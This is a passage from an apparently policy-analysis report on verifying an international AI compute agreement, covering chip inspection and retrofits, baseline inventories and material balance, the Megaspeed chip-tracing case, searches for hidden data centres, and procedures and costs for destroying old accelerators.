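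Petrie and Aarne know of only four devices on sale with the highest US security rating for such enclosures. They think states could probably break these devices, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate, though nobody has publicly done so. One newer approach fills a computer's case with radio waves and detects tampering from changes in how they spread. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) says that a determined attacker might simulate the case to find out what the sensor would detect. TamperSec, where Happel works, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h.

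Repairs could be a greater burden than installation. If a sixth to a third of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 chips would have 46 to 91 failures a day. Someone would have to open a sealed server for each one while an inspector watched. If each repair took an hour, the repairs would occupy 6 to 11 inspectors every day. The owner could instead leave broken chips in place until a monthly visit and accept that up to 3 percent of the site's chips would be idle.

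### Recall for rework

The most intrusive retrofit is to take servers out of the data centre and rebuild them in a workshop that both sides control. Technicians under constant observation could test every chip, replace the network cards and fit enclosures. Such a rebuild may be the only way to install the strongest traffic monitors, which need redesigned hardware next to the chip, according to Baker and colleagues. Technicians still could not add circuits to the chips themselves.

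If a site sent in 5 percent of its servers at a time and each batch was away for two weeks, the whole process would take 40 weeks. Transport would also give the owner a chance to divert chips or substitute others, so inspectors would have to check serial numbers and fingerprints at both ends of the trip.

### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. The table below assumes eight-hour days and 22 working days a month. Two inspectors can count the chips in a server in ten minutes. A team of two technicians and one inspector can replace a server's network cards in two hours, or set up one limited group of 128 chips in a day. The staffing and speeds are illustrative assumptions, and the preparation times come from the estimates above.

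| Measure | Devices | Inspectors | Months on site | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | None | 20 | 1.2 | None |
| Install licensing firmware and check a sample | None | 10 | 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 months |
| Limit traffic between groups | 782 | 10 | 3.6 | No published estimate |
| Replace network cards and seal servers | 100,000 cards | 20 | 7 | 2 to 4 years |

The work is manageable, and replacing the cards would put only about 160 chips out of service at a time. At $25,000 each, the chips cost $2.5 billion. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept extra costs of 1 to 2 percent normally, 5 percent if regulation required it and 20 percent with high-level political support. Based on the price of the chips alone, that is $2,000–4,000, $10,000 and $40,000 per server.

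After installation, inspectors would have to look for tampering. The smaller the violation they want to detect, the more servers they would have to open. This table gives the size of the random sample needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered server, assuming that two inspectors spend two hours on each server and recognise any tampering they see.

| Chips tampered with | Altered servers | Servers to inspect | Inspector-days |
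|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 29 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 125 | about 300 | 150 |
| 80 | 10 | about 3,200 | 1,600 |

In less than two weeks, two inspectors could rule out tampering affecting 10,000 chips. Ruling out tampering affecting as few as 80 chips would take 20 inspectors almost four months, by which time the owner could have altered other servers. Eighty chips would be enough to break MIRI's limit within a year.

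If all compute were in H100s, China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents would fill 19 sites of 100,000 chips each, and the 14 million in the United States would fill 140. Replacing the cards at all these sites in seven months would take 380 inspectors in China and 2,800 in the United States.

### Retrofit, inspect or remove

Inspecting chips without retrofitting them is enough if the agreement only requires them to stay in one place or remain switched off. It is also the only measure available immediately. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. But if the chips keep running jobs that the owner wants to keep secret, inspectors who merely count the chips cannot tell whether the work is permitted. To verify that, the site needs a device, a traffic limit or a shared cluster.

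How strong a retrofit must be depends on the failure rate the agreement can tolerate. The table shows the highest failure rate that would keep freed compute within each of three amounts discussed earlier, assuming the retrofit covers every chip in the country and nothing else is hidden.

| Tolerable hidden compute | China, 1.9 million H100e | United States, 14 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e (balance of power) | 5.3% | 0.7% |
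| 20,000 H100e (final run during a four-year halt) | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 80 H100e (MIRI's limit for new models) | 0.004% | 0.0006% |

The same mechanism needs a failure rate about seven times lower in the United States than in China, because the United States has more chips. Firmware licences with occasional inspections might achieve a failure rate of a few percent. A rate near 0.1 percent would probably require combining vetted devices, seals and frequent sampling. No retrofit described here could realistically meet MIRI's limit while a country keeps millions of chips running.

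Removal is the remaining option if a chip cannot support a sufficiently secure retrofit, or if its owner refuses to admit inspectors. It also makes sense for older chips that provide little compute relative to the effort of monitoring them. A server with eight A100s has about 2.5 H100e, one with eight H100s has 8, and one with eight Blackwells has 20, but a device or an inspection costs about the same for each server. Retrofitting the newest servers first would therefore bring the most compute under the agreement. Removing an A100 server would save inspectors as much work as removing a Blackwell server, but its owner would lose only an eighth as much compute.

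## Declaring chip inventories and checking that they are complete

Inspectors can only retrofit, monitor or remove chips they know about, so an agreement starts with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists its chips. The list is correct if every chip on it exists and is in its stated place, and complete if the party has no other chips that the agreement covers. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting declared sites, but they need evidence from outside the list to check completeness. Gathering that evidence took years in past arms agreements.

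### Which chips and clusters count

There is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues define what is covered by total computing capacity. In MIRI's draft treaty, a "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100e. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count, as would a single NVL72 rack. Each party would have to keep all its covered clusters at declared sites.

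Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including one that would regulate clusters above 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100e) and another that would regulate those above 10^18 (about 1,000 H100e). A lower limit exempts less compute but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect a cluster of 10,000 H100e to be fairly easy to find and one below 100 to be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 H100e partly because lower limits would be harder to enforce, though they accept that the limit may have to fall to 8.

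The original definition counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a violator could exploit this by spreading thousands of chips across small sites, each below 16 H100e, and training one model over the internet. Each site would work on a different part of the training data and share its results with the others. The draft already banned this, since chips that work together count as one cluster. But inspectors who found one site would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any link to the rest.

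MIRI had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for such training. After reviewing published experiments and simulating larger runs, it added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and increases the number of sites required fivefold, to tens of thousands. These figures are rough because the simulation extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried.

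The memory limit hardly affects the newest chips. An unregistered site could hold six Blackwells under either limit. But for the 80-gigabyte A100, the number falls from about 50 under the old definition to 16 under the new one. For the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory but little computing speed, it falls from more than 100 to 13. The amendment therefore matters most in China, where H20s are common.

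### Consumer graphics cards

MIRI's definition also covers gaming cards that someone could repurpose for AI. Its wording on memory needs clarifying, because the definition counts all "accelerator memory" while MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. If all memory counts, 41 of Nvidia's 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 cards in one building would be a covered cluster, but if only high-bandwidth memory counts, only the cards' computing speed would matter.

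Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer cards. Large companies already avoid building clusters from them for legal and practical reasons. A government that tried to build one would have to buy a conspicuous share of the market, and data-centre inspections or foreign intelligence would probably expose it. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone will ever train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers. MIRI's findings make that prediction less certain, although its scenario involves small clusters rather than single machines.

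The case against exempting gaming cards is that the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips and may offer more computing for the money. A small group could use them to run a model or remove its safeguards. Aarne and Petrie reply that such a group would have no powerful model to work on if flexHEG devices kept the leading models secure. Their reply does not address models that developers have already released for download.

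Exempting individual cards seems reasonable in any agreement, but exempting whole clusters is safe only if the agreement would still work with thousands of H100e uncovered. As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. They also mention a small tax on features that gamers rarely need, such as fast networking.

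### The baseline declaration

Under MIRI's draft, each party has 120 days to submit its register to a joint technical body. For every covered cluster, the register lists the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The connections help determine which chips form a single cluster.

States have shared comparable secrets before. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their capital ships. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared weapons and diagrams of the sites.

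A government could compile most of the list quickly. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They expect very high coverage because ownership is so concentrated and export rules already require the owners to keep records. Small owners would take longer to find. Scher and colleagues set out this timetable:

| Clusters above | Under monitoring by |
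|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 |

The last row means the authorities would still be looking for small clusters long after the 120-day legal deadline. This delay is tolerable in one respect, because the large clusters hold most of the chips. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that separate deadlines for each size would give a state more opportunity to hide chips. The draft therefore forbids owners from splitting up a cluster so that it falls below the limit.

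### Comparing the list with production and sales

Nuclear inspectors check a declaration by calculating how much material a state should have, a method known as material balance. For chips, the calculation is:

expected stock = produced + imported − exported − failed − destroyed

Suppose a state has made 1,000,000 chips and imported 500,000. It has exported 200,000, destroyed 50,000 while inspectors watched, and reported that another 150,000 failed. It should have 1,100,000 left. If it declares 1,050,000, inspectors will ask about the other 50,000. The state could then close the gap on paper by raising its reported failures to 200,000. For this reason, MIRI's draft counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

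Smuggled chips do not appear in the importing state's records, but inspectors can add up the declarations of all countries and compare the sum with the makers' total output. The difference includes every smuggled chip. This comparison shows how many chips are missing but not where they are, and it requires many more countries to take part than the United States and China.

Public data suggest how large the difference might be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to a named owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Governments with access to sales records should do better. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret state projects bought their chips through ordinary suppliers at some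 point, and they propose letting foreign inspectors check samples of the sales records.

These records are least reliable where a government controls the seller. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. Beijing could pressure Huawei to do this, and Washington could pressure Nvidia. Google's TPUs are also hard to check because Google uses many of them itself, so no outside buyer has matching records for those chips. Inspectors would need figures from other firms in the supply chain, such as the packaging plants in Taiwan.

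Records also become unreliable as chips pass through middlemen. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which at $25,000 a chip is around 540 chips, or 11 per shipment. That many chips would not affect a balance of power, but it is far more than someone would need to violate MIRI's limits.

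### The gap at Megaspeed

A material balance for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, leaves about 50,000 Nvidia chips unaccounted for. The company imported about 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath, but Nvidia could find only 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most of them appear to be Blackwells. If they were all in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine months.

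The gap does not prove that the chips went to China. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and the two counts may not refer to the same date. A server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear twice in the customs data. Breakage probably explains little of the gap. Even if a third of chips fail each year, all 136,000 would have had to run for more than a year to produce 50,000 failures, and over half were Blackwells, which had not been on sale for long. In Epoch AI's own model, it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

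Investigators have had trouble settling the matter. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected Megaspeed. Singapore's police, who are investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases, found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

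Megaspeed says its business is lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Later that month the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and Singapore said its investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Two years after the case began, there is no public account of where the 50,000 chips are.

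An inspector under an agreement would start with some of the same evidence but could demand the location of each missing chip by serial number. But Megaspeed is a private company, and the customs data and Nvidia's count both came from outside it. A government hiding chips on its own territory controls the customs office and can refuse to let the manufacturer in.

### Why sampling the list is not enough

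Inspectors can check that a list is correct by sampling it, as they would when looking for tampered servers. Suppose they check each chip with probability p, and n of the listed chips are missing or altered. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Checking one chip in 1,000 at random gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip if there are 1,000 of them. Aarne and Petrie use this example for testing newly made devices, though their footnote mislabels this figure as the chance of catching none. Checking three in 1,000 raises the chance of finding one to 95 percent. If there are only 80 bad chips, checking one in 1,000 would catch a violation 8 percent of the time.

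The formula assumes that inspectors draw chips at random from the whole list. If they visit one site in ten, and all the missing chips belong to a single site, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting that site, however many chips are missing. They should also give little notice, because with more time the owner could borrow chips from another site to fill the empty racks.

Such sampling cannot reveal a chip that is not on the list. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 chips and declares 900,000. For each hidden chip, p is zero, so the formula gives zero for any n. Inspectors could find all 900,000 declared chips in place and still learn nothing about the other 100,000.

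They can avoid this problem by drawing serial numbers at random from the makers' records of all chips sold to a state, then asking the state to show them each chip drawn or proof of its destruction. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one hidden chip if the records list 2,000,000 chips.

| Hidden chips | Serial numbers to draw |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 59 |
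| 10,000 | 598 |
| 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| 80 | about 73,500 |

Checking declared inventories against records is an inexpensive way to detect large omissions, but it works only for chips in the records. A state could pass the check while hiding a cluster of smuggled chips or chips from an undeclared factory. It could also blame gaps on poor bookkeeping or theft, so the agreement should specify in advance how many missing chips are allowed.

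### Keeping the register current

MIRI's draft requires an updated register at least every 90 days. A party must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Between visits, inspectors could use location reports or cameras to confirm that chips have stayed in place.

Most changes would probably come from repairs. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 4,100 to 8,200 in 90 days. An owner could report working chips as broken and take them elsewhere, a few at a time, so inspectors would have to see any chips reported as broken, and perhaps test some, before removing them from the register.

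### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the sites may be hard to detect and several small ones can work as one. But if chips have already disappeared from the records, inspectors have to look for the places that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search is needed only at the start, provided that monitoring of new production is secure. They compare what an outsider could notice at sites of different sizes:

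| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

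Satellites can photograph a site without its government's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a 2025 test in which Joshua Clymer used software to find data centres in satellite images. The software found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But newer chips compute more per watt, so 10 megawatts would power Blackwell chips equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace.

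Power records can help reveal hidden data centres because a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do too. US authorities have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every site with an unusually high load, including all aluminium smelters, in case a state has converted one. However, the data come from utilities, and a state hiding a cluster could alter them.

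The search becomes harder if the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. A state could also split 80,000 H100e across eight sites of 10,000, or across 80 sites of 1,000 that satellites would probably miss. But with more sites, more builders, technicians and suppliers would learn that something was there.

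Whistleblowers could therefore be the best source of information about small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 H100e, but give satellites no value at 100 H100e or below. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 92 percent, but with 50 it is 22 percent. The real odds could be much lower, since a government can choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

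Inspectors could also interview engineers and compare their accounts. Intelligence agencies could look for front companies or for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. An agency may be reluctant to reveal how it knows about a site, and Baker and colleagues add that third parties would find such evidence harder to check. Intelligence is most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

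To act on a tip, inspectors need the right to visit sites that are not on the list. Such a visit is called a challenge inspection. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves these inspections, and its decisions require consensus between its initial members, the United States and China. Taken literally, this rule could let either country block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's April 2026 article describes inspections based on one party's suspicion, so the final text should rule out such a veto. A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

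### How long it took with weapons

The IAEA learned that a correct declaration can still be incomplete when it failed to detect secret sites. According to Baker, its stronger system has had no known major failure. That system makes it easier to visit suspect places and relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

South Africa is a favourable precedent because its government cooperated. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October, but it did not disclose until March 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much enriched uranium its pilot plant could have made. At first the uranium-235 figures did not match, and the inspectors and the plant's staff had to reassess how much remained in the waste. In 1993 the IAEA judged the declared amounts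 consistent with past production. In 2010 it reached the broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Large errors can persist even when a state audits itself. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium production in which 2.8 of 111.4 tonnes were "inventory differences", or gaps between the books and the measured stock. That is 2.5 percent of the total, or 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities at 8 kilograms each. The same percentage of the 14 million H100e in the United States would be 350,000. A chip register should be more accurate, because chips have serial numbers and do not get stuck in pipes as plutonium does, but it would depend just as much on old records.

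Inspections have taken longer in less cooperative states. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and then amended the declaration repeatedly. Ten years later, inspectors still did not consider it accurate and complete. Conventional weapons were easier to count, but states disagreed about which ones were covered. After signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union argued that the limits did not apply to three army divisions it had transferred to the navy. The dispute lasted about seven months. Similar disputes could arise under an AI agreement over chips that a state assigns to its armed forces or describes as gaming hardware.

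Verification in these precedents was slow compared with AI training. A state with 80,000 hidden H100e could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in a year, half the time inspectors needed to reach their first conclusion about South Africa. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before an agreement takes effect.

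## Destroying or retiring old accelerators under verification

Once a chip is on the register, the parties can leave it running under a verification mechanism or take it out of use. The second option loses any work the chip could have done, but inspectors no longer have to find out what it is computing.

### When removal makes sense

The case for destroying or retiring chips is clearest for those too old to secure, such as the A100, which also provide little compute for the cost of a retrofit.

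Removing old chips may also suit an owner who will not accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence sites have fewer foreign inspections in exchange for more automated checks. Old chips support few such checks, so a military that wants to keep foreign inspectors out might prefer to give up its A100s.

Inspectors may also be unable to monitor chips for as long as the chips last. They have to return repeatedly to check seals or retrofitted devices, and a government can stop those visits. Destroying the chips prevents their use even if the agreement later collapses.

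Scher and Thiergart suggest modifying existing chips, instead of removing them, so that they are useful only for running models. This would take firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences, so it suits the oldest chips least. They also think someone could probably repurpose today's specialised inference chips for training. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty shows the risk of allowing conversions. It let the United States and Japan turn some of the warships they would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, and two of Japan's conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

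### Power-off, storage, trade-in and destruction

| Option | Time needed to reverse it | Main cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified power-off | Hours or days | Lost use, constant watch | The chips are idle while someone is watching |
| Sealed storage | Weeks or months | Lost use, transport, guards | The chips were still there at the last check |
| Trade-in for chips with a mechanism | Permanent, if the old chips are destroyed | New chips | As good as the new mechanism |
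| Physical destruction | Permanent | The chips' whole value | These chips will never compute again |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, owners must switch off any hardware whose use the treaty's technical body cannot verify, and inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. But a government that expels the inspectors can turn the power back on. A million A100s (about 315,000 H100e) could then finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about three months.

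Storing chips delays their return to use by the time needed to reinstall them. Stored chips are also easier to secure than running servers because their enclosures need no cooling. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures that protect the other bloc's chips, so that both have a reason to make them hard to open. The same idea would work for storage containers. Stored chips keep some of their value, and a state that fears its rival will cheat may want to be able to bring them back. That option is also a weakness, because either side could reopen its warehouses in a crisis.

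Destruction gives the most lasting assurance, but it gains little time if factories keep producing chips. At the 2025 rate of sales, makers would replace 315,000 H100e in nine days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips and their supply chain disappeared, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous project. They still decided against this approach because they think monitoring is feasible and want people to keep the benefits of existing models.

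### What AI proposals say

No AI proposal includes a detailed protocol for destroying chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories. Four of the proposals include kill switches, but none of the categories is chip destruction. In their own scheme, the authorities would monitor or dismantle any hidden capacity they found, but the paper does not describe how to dismantle it.

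MIRI's draft goes furthest, forbidding parties to destroy chips without oversight, requiring a certificate for each destruction, and banning the salvage or resale of parts without permission. It leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. Aarne and Petrie say only that failed flexHEG devices should be sent somewhere like a trusted facility to be destroyed.

Other proposals treat destruction as a threat. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China can each destroy the other's data centres. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. The threat is meant to deter cheating, and the chips survive as long as deterrence works. Krueger's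 *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) instead argues for eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them.

### A possible procedure

A protocol could combine the rules of past arms treaties with the safeguards proposed for new chips:

1. **Identify.** The owner lists the serial numbers of the chips it will give up. Inspectors compare them with the register and the maker's records, and test the chips while they are still in their servers.
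2. **Guard.** Technicians remove the chips in front of inspectors and pack them in containers that carry both sides' seals. Destroying the chips at the data centre would avoid the journey altogether.
3. **Destroy.** Both sides check the seals and serial numbers again, then watch a machine shred each chip. The pieces have to be small enough to ruin every logic die and memory stack, since an intact one could be a spare part for another chip. The US National Security Agency's standard for solid-state drives, which is particles of 2 millimetres, would be more than enough.
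4. **Record.** Both sides film the process, weigh the remains and sign a certificate that lists every serial number.
5. **Deduct.** The technical body removes those numbers from the register. If one of them ever turns up again, inspectors know that someone has copied an identity or faked a certificate.

Destroying or retiring old accelerators should be easier for owners to accept than monitoring, because it reveals very little. The accelerators' high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner can keep the servers' storage drives.

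The work is also cheap compared with the chips. A million A100s fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. If two technicians and an inspector need an hour per server, 60 such teams would finish in about a year. At $200,000 a year per person, they would cost $36 million. Two shredders, each destroying one chip every 10 seconds, would need eight months.

### Broken and fake chips

A cheating owner would want to hand over worthless chips and keep the good ones. Serial numbers prevent the simplest version of this, because destroying a broken chip removes only that chip from the register. The risk is greater if the agreement requires a party to give up a set amount of computing capacity, because the party could try to meet the quota with broken chips. An owner might also put a working chip's serial number on a broken one.

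A test before removal would expose most of these substitutions. Inspectors would disconnect a server from the network, so that no other machine can supply the results, and run calculations whose results only they know. A dead chip returns no results, and a weaker model with a false label runs too slowly or has too little memory. Inspectors can also check that the number stored in the chip's electronics matches the label. Chips that fail should still go into the shredder, but they should not count towards the quota.

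As with tampered servers, a random sample would reveal large numbers of fakes with few tests but could easily miss a few dozen, so it may be simpler to test every chip. Testing all 125,000 servers, 100 at a time for ten minutes each, would take 26 working days.

Inspectors should also X-ray some chips just before shredding, in case someone switched them after the test, and compare the images with the maker's drawings. Inspectors need the drawings because genuine chips can look odd. The A100, for example, has six positions for memory stacks but uses only five.

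### Lessons from weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. Within three years, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched. According to Baker, each state declared the number, type and location of its missiles, and the other checked mostly by simple measurements. The treaty let both countries remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, so the most valuable parts survived. A chip agreement should not allow the same for the logic die and memory, because those are the parts it most needs destroyed.

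Destroying the declared missiles did not account for weapons in other countries or stop new production. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had given SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing. The United States later judged a new Russian missile to be a violation and left the treaty in 2019.

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 30 states destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, artillery pieces, aircraft and other weapons by late 1995, mostly those their armies needed least. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. After protests it promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them, but Russia missed the deadline. NATO countries also passed newer tanks to allies, who scrapped older ones in their place.

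Destroying chemical weapons took much longer. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the last of it was destroyed in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Much of the delay came from the danger of handling the material, which chips do not pose. Undeclared stocks are more relevant to chips. Libya's new government found hundreds of undeclared shells filled with mustard agent after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes in 2013 and 2014, yet UN-backed investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

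In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons, so inspectors spent years trying to reconstruct the amounts from fragments and incomplete records. Doubts about what remained became part of the case for war in 2003. A state that shreds its chips without inspectors present could face similar suspicion, even if it destroys every chip it claims to.

Baker also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Old chips could serve as a similar trial, because a mistake with A100s would reveal less and do less harm than one with Blackwells.

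### What a million A100s are worth

A million A100s amount to 315,000 H100e, which would take about 126,000 Blackwells to replace. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a Blackwell at $30,000 to $40,000, so the replacements would cost $3.8 billion to $5 billion, excluding servers and networking.

The old chips are worth less than that because they use more electricity. If a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power, the A100s need roughly 800 megawatts and the Blackwells 300. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the extra power costs $350 million a year. A buyer who expected to use the A100s for three more years should pay about $1 billion less for them than for the Blackwells, or $2.7 billion to $4 billion. This is a rough estimate, and prices could be much higher where buyers cannot get new chips, as in China.

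A trade-in would preserve the owner's computing capacity and leave inspectors with an eighth as many chips to watch. Destruction without replacement would give up 315,000 H100e, about 1.6 percent of the world total by Epoch AI's count. That equals 2 percent of American capacity but 17 percent of China's. For running models, the loss could be larger than the H100e figure. The 80-gigabyte A100 moves data to and from memory at 60 percent of an H100's speed, so on work limited by that speed, a million A100s perform closer to 600,000 H100s.

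### Who pays

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips there. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

When governments compensate owners for their chips, the valuation date could matter more than the method. A ban on large training runs would lower chip prices, so owners will want the price from before the agreement, while treasuries will want the price from after it. Governments should also pay only for chips that were in the country before a cut-off date, because a generous offer would otherwise attract smuggled chips.

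At Blackwell prices, an H100e costs $12,000 to $16,000. Compensating owners for half of the 14 million H100e in the United States would cost $84 billion to $112 billion, and doing the same for half of China's 1.9 million would cost $11 billion to $15 billion. Each government could pay the owners in its own country, or one could subsidise the other, as the United States did when it helped pay to destroy Russia's chemical weapons.

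### Equal or proportional cuts

The table compares three rules, using estimates for the end of 2025.

| Rule | United States keeps (H100e) | China keeps (H100e) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 14 million | 1.9 million | 7.4 to 1 |
| Each destroys 1 million | 13 million | 900,000 | 14.4 to 1 |
| Each destroys half | 7 million | 950,000 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Both reduce to 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1 to 1 |

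China would have little reason to accept destroying equal numbers of accelerators, which would double the American advantage. An equal ceiling would require the United States to destroy 89 percent of its capacity and China to destroy 21 percent. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both sides ended with none of the missiles the treaty covered, and the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles. Proportional cuts seem the easiest to negotiate because they keep the current balance, though the weaker side may come to resent having that balance written into an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

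Even proportional cuts may hurt one side more than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' compute. The same objection applies to negotiated cuts and would grow stronger as AI does more of a country's work.

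Whichever rule they choose, the parties should measure cuts by computing capacity, not by number of chips. A state with a million A100s and a million Blackwells could destroy half its chips by scrapping the A100s and lose only 11 percent of its compute.

Proportional cuts also reward a state for declaring fewer chips than it has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 1.12 million H100e for China, excluding smuggled chips. If China had 1.9 million, declared 1.12 million and destroyed half of those, it would keep 1.34 million, or 71 percent of its original stock. Small omissions matter more when cuts are deeper. If the United States hid 5 percent of its 14 million H100e and destroyed 90 percent of the rest, it would keep about 2 million instead of the intended 1.4 million.

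## Can China make its own AI chips? Huawei, SMIC and memory supply

Reducing a state's stock of existing chips achieves little if its own factories can replace them with chips that lack the agreement's hardware mechanisms. China is the best test of this, because US export controls have pushed it to build its own supply chain. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend series, China's leading AI chips, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main Chinese maker of the memory they need. On current forecasts, China will not match American output this decade. But it can already make enough chips to break a strict agreement, and it will probably soon make enough to break a looser one.

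### Logic dies

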